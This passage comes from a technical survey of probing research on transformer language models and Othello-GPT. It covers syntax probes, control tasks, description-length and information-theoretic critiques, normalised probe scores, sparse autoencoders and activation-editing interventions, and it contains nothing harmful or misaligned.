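The distance probe gives "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat" trees of the same shape, so it doesn't show who chases whom. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, proposed that the missing information lies in the direction from one word's vector to the other's. Their polar probe is again a single matrix B, but it is trained on two objectives. The first is the same as before. The second pushes the vectors B(h_i − h_j) of two links to be parallel if the links have the same type (two subjects, say) and at right angles if they don't.

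To identify a link's type, the method averages the vectors for each type and picks the average most nearly parallel to the new link's vector. Whether the two vectors point in the same direction or opposite directions shows which word is the head.

Each method was scored on how well the angle between two links indicates whether they share a type, where 50% is chance. The polar probe scored 95%, the structural probe 74%, and the raw activations 80%. A polar probe trained on a network with random weights scored 50%. The raw activations do well probably because nouns lie near nouns and verbs near verbs, so the line from a verb to a noun already carries some information about the relation.

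A stricter score counts a link as correct only if both words, the type and the direction are all right. On this measure, the polar probe reached 70.2% for BERT-large, 62.9% for Llama-2-7B and 60.6% for Mistral-7B, all at layer 16. BERT has an advantage over Llama-2 and Mistral, which are next-token predictors from 2023 and read from left to right. In such a network, the vector for "dog" is computed before the verb appears, so the vector for "barks" has to encode the whole link.

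The polar probe's two goals also conflict. In "big old dog", both adjectives have the same type of link to "dog". If those links were exactly parallel and one unit long, "big" and "old" would land on the same point, and the spanning tree would join them to each other. The probe can meet both goals only approximately, which may reduce its accuracy.

*Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) applied the distance probe to a version of BERT trained on many languages, to test whether the network encodes syntax differently in each one. It compared the dimensions that B keeps, called the "syntactic subspace", across languages. These subspaces were approximately the same, so a matrix fitted to one language also recovers a good part of the trees in another. Rules about particular English words can't easily explain this, but rules about word classes might, since a rule like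 "link a determiner to the next noun" works in many languages.

### Long links and deep nesting

All of these scores are averages over ordinary text, where a large share of links join neighbouring words. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) looked at which links the probes get wrong. They trained structural and polar probes on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, using hand-parsed English web text. They then tested the probes on held-out web sentences and on 80,000 artificial sentences whose trees they knew. The artificial sentences had one to three levels of nesting, in one of three forms:

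- prepositional phrases: "The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves"
- centre embedding: "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves"
- right branching: "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves"

Each level adds an attractor, which is a noun that a reader could mistake for the subject of another verb. To test the effect of distance without attractors, the paper also uses sentences with only adverbs between the subject and verb, such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves". In each case it checks whether the probe's tree links the subject to the verb.

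Distance between linked words lowered accuracy the most. A separation of three words, with only adverbs in between, was enough to lower it by about 40 percentage points. The polar probe's accuracy declined more slowly than the structural probe's. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that the polar probe relies less on how close the words are because it also has to predict the type of link.

Accuracy on the web text also fell with depth, meaning how far the head of a link lay from the root. At a depth of ten, the probes did no better than raw distances between activations, computed without B. The centre-embedded sentences separate depth from distance, because the innermost subject and verb are always next to each other ("the fox protects"). Accuracy on this pair still fell as the nesting grew deeper. But within a single centre-embedded sentence, the probes did better on the inner pairs than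 on the outer ones, which are shallower but further apart, so distance had the larger effect when the two factors conflicted.

With just one prepositional phrase between subject and verb, as in "The dog near cats barks", the polar probe produced more wrong parses than right ones. It tended to link the verb to both nouns and miss the link between the preposition and its noun. This happened somewhat less with BERT than with the other two networks. The result is less encouraging than the examples in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, where the subject and verb stayed close in BERT-large however many nouns came between them, even when the verb had the wrong number. But those examples were only a handful of sentences, and their trees had other mistakes. In the larger test of the polar probe, errors were more frequent when the verb had the wrong number.

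The polar probe also made more mistakes when the attractor matched the subject in number (both singular or both plural) than when it didn't. Next-word prediction shows the opposite pattern. A matching attractor makes language models more confident in the correct verb form, because either noun leads to the right verb. The probe's errors are therefore a poor guide to the network's errors.

The probes' accuracy depended little on how predictable the words were. Diego-Simón and colleagues measured predictability with surprisal, −log p for a word given the words before it. They found little or no relation between surprisal and accuracy in the web text, and slight effects in opposite directions for the two linked words in the artificial sentences. If the probes had been relying on familiar word combinations, one would expect rarer combinations to cause more errors.

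The results fit the view that these networks hold mostly a set of links between nearby words better than the view that they hold a tree, but the probe could be responsible. It learned from text in which adjacent links are by far the most common, so a matrix that favours neighbours gets a good training score. Diego-Simón and colleagues offer this as one explanation. They also suggest that the networks may store syntax in a curved form that no linear probe can capture, or may not represent it accurately. They propose training a probe on sentences with many long links, which would help to separate these possibilities.

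### Nonsense words and synonyms

Syntax is supposed to be independent of meaning, so a probe that detects syntax should work on nonsense. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) took treebank sentences and replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words that had suitable endings. "The dog near cats barks" might become "The plood near smerps glinks", which has the same syntax tree. They trained probes for the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a variant of BERT) on normal sentences, then tested them on the nonsense sentences.

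They used two probes, the structural probe and the perceptron probe, which also estimates distances but is trained to get the final tree right. The perceptron probe's UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three networks. A lot of structure remained, since on BERT the probe still scored 20.4 points above a baseline that uses only each word and its position.

The structural probe fared worse. It was scored here by its correlation with true distances and compared with a baseline that ignores the words and always gives the most common tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2, the only next-token predictor of the three, scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 obtained by simply linking each word to the next.

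Such simple baselines do well partly because there are few possible trees. A five-word sentence has only 5³ = 125 without directions or labels, and some are far more common than others. Adding directions and UD's 36 relation types raises the number to 5 × 125 × 36⁴, or just over a billion, so a good labelled score, like the polar probe's, is harder to get by chance.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that BERT lacks syntax. The probes were trained only on normal sentences, where meaning is a useful clue, and may have learned to rely on it unnecessarily. A fair test would also train them on nonsense sentences, but there weren't enough invented words for that.

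In *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2023) replaced up to three words in a sentence with synonyms from a dictionary database. They tried several versions of each sentence and kept the one that lowered the probe's score the most. With two words replaced, UUAS fell by 16 to 28 points for BERT, depending on the layer, and by 18 to 21 points for RoBERTa. They conclude that the networks' syntactic representations are brittle.

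That conclusion is hard to accept as it stands. The paper also reports the same test on GloVe and Word2Vec, older methods that give each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence. Such vectors can't contain the tree of a particular sentence, yet probes on them scored only slightly below probes on BERT, and their scores fell by comparable amounts (24 points for GloVe and 11 for Word2Vec). The probes had three layers and around ten million parameters, so they could evidently work out much of the tree from the words alone, and the drop in scores was at least partly a failure of the probe's own parsing. Other researchers use control tasks with arbitrary labels to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. Some of the synonyms also spoil the sentence, as when "Environment Canada spokeswoman" becomes "surround Canada spokeswoman" and "close to the Hudson River" becomes "finis to the Hudson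 River".

These two studies and the one by Diego-Simón and colleagues all find that probes rely on clues other than grammar, such as which words are close together or which meanings go together. Their results on word choice seem to conflict, since unpredictable words made almost no difference in one study, while replacing words made a large difference in the other two. But an unpredictable real word is still one the network has learned. If "carburettor" appears in a surprising place, its vector still marks it as a noun and a thing, whereas an invented word gives the network little to use beyond its ending and its neighbours. So the probes may not need predictable words but may well need familiar ones, which is still a problem for a probe meant to read only syntax.

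### Which grammar?

The correct tree for a sentence depends on the annotation scheme. In "dog near cats", Universal Dependencies (UD) makes "cats" the head of "near cats", so "dog" is one link from "cats" and two from "near". The labels that Hewitt and Manning used make the preposition the head, as does a variant of UD called Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD). This swaps the two distances. A probe can be trained on either scheme, and the better fit might indicate how the network organises the sentence. Across 13 treebanks in different languages, trees read from BERT and ELMo mostly fitted UD better than SUD.

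This compares two human schemes, and the network may use neither. One method works without trained probes. It hides words from BERT and measures how much this changes the way the network processes the other words. The resulting English trees differ from those of Universal Dependencies (UD) in several major ways that don't correspond to anything in linguistic theory.

A probe trained on UD distances can still pick up structure that UD leaves out. In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin (2026) looked for phases, a concept from Noam Chomsky's Minimalist Program. A phase is a chunk of a sentence that, once complete, is closed to the rest of the grammar except at its edge. According to the theory, "what" in "What did she think he ate?" starts as the object of "ate" and moves to the front, crossing phase boundaries on the way. Chen and Chin built 1,000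 sets of three questions like the following, and measured the probe's distance between the subject and verb of the second clause ("him" and "eat", or "he" and "ate").

| Question | Phase boundaries that "what" crosses | Links between subject and verb | Places between subject and verb | Probe distance, compared with the first question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What did she see him eat? | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
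| What did she expect him to eat? | 2 | 1 | 2 | longer |
| What did she think he ate? | 3 | 1 | 1 | shorter |

The result in the last column held at a majority of layers in all 13 networks tested. These were next-token predictors from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The differences were about 0.1 to 0.3, compared with typical distances of 2 to 3.

The word "to" could explain why the second question has a longer distance, but not why the third has a shorter one. Chen and Chin explain both through phases. In the second question, a phase boundary separates the subject from the verb, which increases the distance. The third also has such a boundary, but a larger phase contains both words, which decreases the distance. This explanation requires the extra assumption that words in the same phase have more similar vectors. It also requires the larger phase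 to decrease the distance more than the boundary increases it, which the theory of phases alone doesn't settle.

There are two simpler possible explanations. "He ate" is an ordinary subject with an ordinary past-tense verb, like most of the pairs the probe trained on, so the probe may just recognise it more easily. The probe could also be using different link counts. Chen and Chin mention that some analyses attach "him" to "expect" instead of "eat", which makes the distance two links. They checked with an automatic parser that the count stayed the same across conditions. If the probe had still learned the other analysis for the first two questions, it would put "he" and "ate" closest together, as observed. But it should then also put "what" closer to "he" in the third question, and in all 13 networks the probes put them further apart.

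To rule out effects of the wording itself, Chen and Chin used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. They ran the network on "What did she expect him to eat?" but replaced the residual stream at "expect" with the one from "think" in a matching question. The words being measured stayed the same. If the network treats the clause as the kind that follows "think", then "him" and "eat" should move closer together, while "what" and "him" should move apart. Patching in the other direction should do the reverse.

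All four predicted shifts appeared in 8 of the 13 networks, and 11 showed the full pattern in at least one direction. Replacing a verb with another of the same class had no consistent effect. In Qwen3-4B, the subject and verb moved farther apart instead of closer together as predicted. Chen and Chin have no principled explanation for why particular networks deviate.

The patching shows that the main verb affects how the network represents the clause after it, in a way that the words of the clause alone can't explain. It is less clear whether it shows phases, since a network that only distinguished clauses with a tensed verb from clauses without one might behave in much the same way. Chen and Chin measured the effect on later activations, whereas causal studies of agreement also measure effects on the words the network predicts.

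### What the field has studied

In January 2026, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda published *The Grammar of Transformers*, a systematic review of 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models. It covers work up to July 2025 and collects more than 3,000 results.

Some of the results that are easiest to compare across studies come from BLiMP, a set of English sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". A network passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, and the average across the reviewed studies was 72%. The best network matched or beat people in 7 of 11 categories.

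Networks do best on agreement, where the median score is above 85% in every category. They do worse where grammar depends on meaning, with medians below 75% for which noun a pronoun can refer to, words like "any" that need a negative context, and quantifiers. The median is also below 75% for "islands", the parts of a sentence that a question word can't move out of. Outside BLiMP, in results from 113 languages, accuracy rises by about 7 percentage points with each step up on a five-level scale of how much digital material a language has.

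Of 147 studies that used probes, 85% found the syntactic information they were looking for, and the middle layers most often gave the best results. Graichen and colleagues note that publication bias may have raised this figure. The success rate hardly differs between grammatical phenomena, although networks' behaviour on the same phenomena differs a good deal. This suggests that probing does not measure how well a network handles a construction.

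The evidence is also narrow. English is the only language in 69% of the articles, and BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results. Most of what researchers know about syntax inside transformers therefore concerns English and networks that fill in missing words, while the systems people now use predict the next token. Few studies deal with pronoun reference, negation or ellipsis, where grammar and meaning interact. Only 19% of the studies intervene on the network, and the rest are observational.

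## What a probe score can and cannot show

Of the studies that use probes to look for syntax, 85% report finding it, which may mean the method is too lenient. A probe can score well because it learned the task from its own training labels, or because the answer was easy to work out from the input. Researchers have devised checks for both problems, but have argued about most of them.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

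A large enough probe can score well at labeling parts of speech even if the network never separated nouns from verbs. If the vector for "dog" only identifies the word, the probe can still learn from its labels that "dog" is a noun, that "saw" is usually a verb, and so on through the vocabulary.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can learn on its own. Their control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag that stays the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. The network can't have learned these tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. The table gives their results (in %) for the first layer of ELMo, with 45 possible tags.

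| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear one on the real tags and 21.6 points higher on the random ones. The two probes seem equally good at reading parts of speech, but the linear one gives much better evidence about the network because it memorises less, though it still memorises a lot.

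Hewitt and Liang also built a control task for dependency links, in which each word always attaches to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. A probe with one large hidden layer did slightly better on this task than on the real links (93.0% against 92.3%). Very small hidden layers improved accuracy on the real links relative to the control task. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training and was the most popular way to restrain one, did not reliably do so.

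A control has to match whatever the probe could exploit, such as a word's identity or a state's position. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run would recover the correct answer. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. One of the controls therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers studied did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

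Two criticisms of control tasks seem right to some degree. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that a simple lookup table solves a control task as well as anything can. Choosing probes for their selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising, although knowing a language partly depends on memory. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that random tags can only come from the probe. Its own probing method got 74% of them right, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but its other tests suggested the opposite. A random tag depends only on the word's identity, which the activations do carry, so a high control score may just mean that words are easy to identify at that layer.

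### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure of how much effort a probe needs to reach it. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She sends a first block of labels without any help from a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue in this way to the end. With K possible labels and blocks ending at t₁, t₂, and so on, the total cost is

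L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(labels in the next block | probe trained on all earlier blocks).

In an invented example, Alice sends 1,000 labels for square D5, each "mine", "yours" or "empty". Without a probe, each label takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, for a total of 1,585. Suppose she sends the first 100 labels this way (158 bits), and a probe trained on them gives each later label a probability of 0.95. The other 900 labels then take 0.074 bits each, which brings the total to about 225. If the probe had learned more slowly and gave each later label a probability of only 0.5, those labels would take one bit each, and the total would be about 1,058. So a probe that reaches high accuracy only after seeing most of the data still has a long code.

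Voita and Titov applied this to the real and random tags, using a large probe with two hidden layers. Code lengths are in thousands of bits. Sending the tags without a probe would take about 5,100.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors without context) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
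| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, because a word alone determines its random tag but not always its real one ("love" can be a noun or a verb). But the random tags need a longer code, since the probe has to learn them one word at a time. Accuracy at layer 0 was higher for the random tags in eight of ten probe designs, but their code was not shorter in any of the ten.

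A second version of the method adds a direct penalty for the probe's weights and gave similar results. It also prunes the probe during training. Hidden layers started with 1,000 units each, and probes for real tags kept between 33 and 75 units per layer, while probes for random tags kept between 137 and 481.

### Untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, but a probe can often recover the words of a sentence from the vectors the network produces. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018) found that its best trained networks beat untrained ones by only a few percentage points when the probes were trained on all the available labels. The paper suggests that the gap was small because the probes memorised which tags went with which combinations of words.

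Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's second layer with an untrained layer placed on top of ELMo's word vectors. A linear probe for parts of speech got 96.6% on the trained layer and 96.3% on the untrained one. A probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the untrained layer, 97.1% against 97.0%. These similar accuracies do not show that the second layer encodes nothing about parts of speech. Selectivity was much higher on the trained layer (31.4 against 20.6 for the linear probe), which suggests that the probe relied less on recognising individual words there. The untrained layer also receives ELMo's trained word vectors, so its accuracy depends partly on training.

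Code length separates trained from untrained networks better, but the untrained network still does well. To encode the types of dependency links, Voita and Titov need 175,000 bits with word vectors alone, 106,000 with randomly weighted layers on top, and 74,000 with the trained first layer. Randomly mixing the context gives about two thirds of the reduction that the trained layer gives. Voita and Titov say context helps at least twice as much in the trained network, which is true of the compression ratios but not of the number of bits saved.

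Li and colleagues' nonlinear Othello probes pass this check, since they did far worse on an untrained network than on the trained one. Their linear black-and-white probes did only a few points better on the trained network, and a gap that small is hard to interpret.

### No more information than the input

Pimentel and colleagues raised a more basic objection. Let S be the input, R the activations that the network computes from it, and T the property of interest. The mutual information I(T; S) is the number of bits that S gives about T. Processing can't add information about T, so

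I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).

If no two inputs produce exactly the same activations, one could in principle recover S from R. The inequality then holds in the other direction as well, and

I(T; R) = I(T; S).

Read literally, the claim that Othello-GPT's activations contain information about the board is true but trivial, because the list of moves it receives as input already determines the whole board. Even an untrained network contains all of that information if it keeps different games distinct. Similarly, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does.

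Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers who want to measure information should use the most powerful probe they can train. A probe's average −log p for the correct label is never lower than the true uncertainty about T given R. Subtracting this average from the total uncertainty about T therefore gives a lower bound on the information R carries about T, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, it makes no difference whether the probe "learned the task" or the network encoded it.

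They then measured how much more information a multilingual BERT gives than fastText, which assigns each word a vector that ignores the sentence. For parts of speech, BERT gave more information in only five of eleven languages. For the types of dependency links, it gave more in all eleven, but the gain was under 5% in five of them, and the largest, in English, was about 12%. The negative gains for parts of speech must come from imperfect probes, because BERT's vectors also identify the word and so can't contain less information than fastText's. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) notes that, in general, such a difference is accurate when both probes fall about equally short of the best possible prediction.

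Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accept the mathematics but reject the conclusion. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text does, because mutual information ignores the work of decrypting it. Anyone who wants to know the topic would still prefer the plain text. They therefore measure usable information, which counts only what a chosen family V of probes can extract:

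H_V(T | R) = the lowest average −log p(T) that any probe in V can reach using R
I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

Here H_V(T) is the same quantity for a probe that sees no activations. Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase as a network computes. If V contains only linear probes, the owner of D5 is hard to recover from the list of moves but easy to recover from the middle layers of a trained Othello-GPT, because of the computation the network has done. The choice of V is therefore a hypothesis about the form in which the network stores the information. Description length also requires choosing what kind of probe Alice and Bob train.

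The dispute is narrower than it looks, because Pimentel and colleagues themselves recommend that future work study how easy information is to extract, although they didn't know of a good definition of "easy".

Measuring usable information also allows a fairer comparison with a baseline. A layer that encoded a word's part of speech only when the word is ambiguous would score worse than plain word vectors, since most words are unambiguous, even though it would contain the information the word vectors lack. Conditional probing gives the probe both the baseline vector and the layer's vector, then subtracts the score of a probe given only the baseline vector. By the ordinary comparison, layer 1 of ELMo has 0.20 bits more usable information about parts of speech than the word vectors, and layer 2 has 0.16 bits more. With conditional probing, the figures are 0.22 and 0.20. So about half of the apparent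 drop from layer 1 to layer 2 was information about the word itself, which the word vectors already supply.

### Floors, ceilings and headroom

High selectivity, where a probe scores much better on real labels than on random ones, can show that the probe isn't memorising. But the probe may still be reading something simpler that tends to go along with the property. In Othello, a probe for who owns a disc now could score well by reading who placed it, since the two often match. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to mean that a network genuinely encodes a property.

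Garg proposes to place every probe score between two reference points. The floor is the score that a classifier can reach from a stated set of simple facts about the input. The ceiling is the best score possible from the whole input. The distance between them is the headroom, and

normalised score = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A score of 0 means the probe does no better than the simple facts alone allow, and 1 means it reaches the ceiling, the best possible result. In Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. Garg used three sets of simple facts for the floor. Each set includes the previous one, and none requires working out which discs a move flips. On test games, the linear probe was right on 74.5% of squares with black-and-white labels and 98.6% with "mine" and "yours".

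| Facts behind the floor | Floor, black/white | Normalised score, linear probe | Floor, mine/yours | Normalised score, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square and move number | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Also whether and by whom the square was played in the last four moves, and its distance from the latest move | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Also who placed a disc there, and how long ago | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

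With the rounded floors in the last row, the calculations are

black/white: (0.745 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.28
mine/yours: (0.986 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.93,

and Garg's −0.30 and 0.92 come from the unrounded ones. The linear black-and-white probe does worse than someone who knows who placed every disc and never works out a flip. This isn't because the floor had a more flexible classifier, since a linear classifier with the same facts reached 0.76. The linear "mine" and "yours" probe recovers 92% of what the flips add.

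A nonlinear black-and-white probe recovered only 45% of the headroom, probably an underestimate because Garg trained it on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than the original work used. Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probe was right on 98.3% of squares, which would be about 90% of the headroom if their test games were comparable. So their main result still holds, and only the linear black-and-white scores are uninformative.

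The normalised score depends heavily on how the floor is set. Garg notes that a floor that approximated flips with rules of thumb would be higher. If such rules reached, say, 0.95, the same linear probe would score only (0.986 − 0.95) / 0.05 = 0.72. So the 92% is evidence against the network ignoring flips, but not against it handling them with many local rules.

The same method changes the interpretation of some well-known results on language models. Earlier research found that linear probes on Llama-2 could predict the coordinates of places from their names. For places around the world, a classifier given only the spelling of the name explains 61% of the variation, and the probes explain 88% to 91%. For places in New York City, spelling explains 33%, while the probes explain 22% for the smaller model and 36% for the larger one. Names that contain a borough or a street number could account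 for all of the probes' success in New York.

A low score can mislead as well. Garg trained transformers to combine the results of simulated studies, a task where the probe score's floor and ceiling are known exactly. When the studies became noisier, the probe's score for their total precision fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The normalised score rose from 0.78 to 0.82, so the lower raw score didn't mean the network's representation had got worse.

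The right floor is less clear for syntax. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell note that baselines with no syntax in them already score high. If the floor is the 59.8% of links that Hewitt and Manning's structural probe found in an untrained layer, and the ceiling is 100%, ELMo's first layer, at 77.0%, would close 43% of the gap between them. That is still a substantial effect of training, but it gives a very different impression from the raw score of 77%.

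### Readable but unused

Selectivity, code length and normalised scores can't show whether the network uses the information a probe finds, because they compare activations with labels and don't measure what later layers do with those activations. If two networks were identical up to layer 5, but only one used the direction for "D5 is mine" in its later layers, every probe at layer 5 would give the same result for both.

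A probe can also easily find information that the network doesn't use. In Hewitt and Liang's comparison, a probe could read parts of speech from untrained layers with 96% accuracy, even though nothing had been trained to use them. In a transformer, information that an early layer needed can also stay in the residual stream long after the network has stopped needing it. Testing whether the network uses what a probe reads requires an intervention.

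### Looking for the board without labels

A probe also only finds what a researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels to train, so it might show which features the network itself works with. It approximates each vector of activations x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where the d's are fixed directions of length 1, one for each feature, b is a constant vector, and the f's say how strongly each feature is active on this input. Training minimises the error of the approximation plus a penalty, λ(f₁ + f₂ + …), which keeps most of the f's at zero.

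Othello is a good test of autoencoders because researchers know which features they hope to find. A first attempt in 2024 found few of them. Linear probes on a newly trained Othello network detected 180 of the 192 combinations of square and label with an AUROC above 0.9. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one.) Only nine of the autoencoder's 1,024 features met this standard for any square, and all nine detected empty squares. Moving to earlier layers and changing the autoencoder's design raised the count to 33. This network was less well trained than the original, with an error rate of about 5%, but another group reported very similar results on the original.

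The penalty may be part of the problem. Suppose two neighbouring squares usually have the same owner, and the network has a direction for each, at right angles and equally strong. With one feature per square, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. With a single feature for "both squares are mine", which points along the sum of the two directions, it is √2, about 1.41. So the penalty can lead an autoencoder to learn features for common groups of discs even if the network represents each square separately.

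Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, turned the question into a benchmark with two scores. For coverage, they find the single feature that best detects each fact about the board, such as "a knight is on f3", and average the F1 scores of these features. For reconstruction, which can use many features per fact, they first use 1,000 labelled games to find features that, when active, correctly indicate some fact at least 95% of the time. On 1,000 new games, they then count a fact as true if any of its features is active, and compute the F1 score of the resulting board. Neither score counts empty squares. The table shows the best results from more than 500 autoencoders for each type of game.

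| Score | Autoencoder on an untrained network | Autoencoder on the trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, Othello | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Coverage, chess | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Reconstruction, Othello | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Reconstruction, chess | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

The features together give nearly the whole Othello board, but there usually isn't one feature for each disc. We would expect this if many features stand for groups of discs. The result is therefore compatible with the 2024 count, which tested for a single feature per square and label. Karvonen and colleagues also had a better network and larger autoencoders, so the improvement can't be attributed to the change of test alone. Their autoencoders train without labels, but someone needs labelled boards to find out what the features mean.

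A board probe would never have found some of the chess features, such as one that was active when a rook threatened a queen anywhere on the board. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, a 2025 comparison of the two methods on Othello-GPT, likewise concluded that autoencoders show features made up of several parts better, while probes mainly find what helps with classification. The results also seem to depend on which activations the autoencoder is trained on. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) trained one on the output of each attention and MLP module of Othello-GPT, instead of on the residual stream. It found features for single discs in the middle layers, such as "e2 is own piece", and features for empty squares and legal moves in later layers. It did not measure what share of the board these features cover.

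Karvonen and colleagues introduced a newer design that gradually changes the penalty from a sum of the f's to a sum of the f's raised to the power 0.2, which comes closer to counting the active features. Coverage improved, but this penalty favours grouped features even more. In the example with two squares, the penalty is still 2 for separate features but only about 1.07 for the combined one.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested a design that nests small sets of features inside larger ones and found no clear advantage over four older designs on the chess network. Cao and colleagues tried eight designs for finding illegal moves in Othello-GPT without labels, and only some improved on the raw activations.

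### How far decoding alone can go

In the network trained on random Othello games, a single weighted sum of the activations is enough to tell, for almost every square, whether the disc there belongs to the player to move or to the opponent. Disc placement alone can't account for this, so the network must have computed most of the effects of the flips by the middle layers. It may have done so by replaying the game, or by using a large set of local rules that nearly always give the same board.

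The claim is weaker for sentences than for board positions. Training makes many of the links in a human-drawn grammatical tree easier to read from the network than word identity, word order or random mixing would make them. The effect is clearest for links between nearby words.

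## Changing the encoded board and watching the moves

To test whether a network uses the board position that a probe decodes from its activations, researchers change the activations until the probe decodes a different board, while keeping the input moves the same. They then check whether the network's predictions change to the moves that are legal on the altered board.

### Turning over one disc

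Li and colleagues made their edits with the nonlinear probe, keeping its weights fixed and adjusting the activations instead. Let x be the residual stream at the latest move, p(x) the probe's output, and B′ the target board, which differs from the current one in a single square. They repeat the step

x ← x − α · ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x

where L is a loss that gets smaller as the probe gives B′ a higher probability, and α sets the size of the step.

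Doing this at one layer is usually not enough. Attention in the next layer reads from the positions of earlier moves, where the activations still belong to the original game, and can write the original board back in. In one of their examples, Li and colleagues flipped the disc on C4, and one layer later the probe found it in its old colour again. They therefore edit repeatedly:

1. Run the network on the unaltered moves up to layer 4.
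2. Change x at the latest move until the probe reports the target board.
3. Compute the next layer from the edited x and the unedited vectors at earlier moves.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 through layer 8, then read off the predicted moves.

In the C4 example, the disc stopped reverting after a few rounds.

The test used 1,000 positions that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it can't. If the altered board has N legal moves, the score is the number of illegal moves among the network's N most likely moves plus the number of legal moves missing from them. Turning over E5 after F5 D6 C5, for example, makes F6 illegal and gives White six legal moves. If F6 is still in the network's top six, at least one legal move is missing, so there are at least two errors. The table gives the average number of errors per position, along with later results from Nanda and colleagues.

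| Method | Change to the board | Errors without editing | Errors after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps | Flip a disc, reachable positions | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Gradient steps | Flip a disc, unreachable positions | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Gradient steps | Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 |
| Adding one vector per layer | Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Adding one vector per layer | Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

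Since errors come in pairs, 0.12 means about one wrong move in every 17 positions.

The unreachable positions matter most for the dispute about local rules. No legal game leads to these boards, so a rule about moves, such as "if C5 has just followed D6, allow B6", doesn't apply to them. The later layers must be using information about what the squares contain. But they could still use many small rules about squares, since whether F6 is legal depends only on the lines that run through F6. Editing the encoded board also doesn't show how the network computed it.

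Li and colleagues used the same edits to find out which squares matter for a given move. They changed each square in turn and measured how far the probability of the network's top move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, which is reasonable because whether a move is good depends on more of the board than whether it is legal.

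### One vector is enough

With the "mine" and "yours" labels, Nanda and colleagues could replace the repeated gradient steps with a single addition,

x ← x + α · d,

where d is the linear probe's direction for, say, "D5 is mine". They added such a vector at every layer and got results as good as those of the gradient method. In 1,000 positions from late in the game, the average was still only 0.11 errors, even though the network often settles on the legal moves there before it has the full board right.

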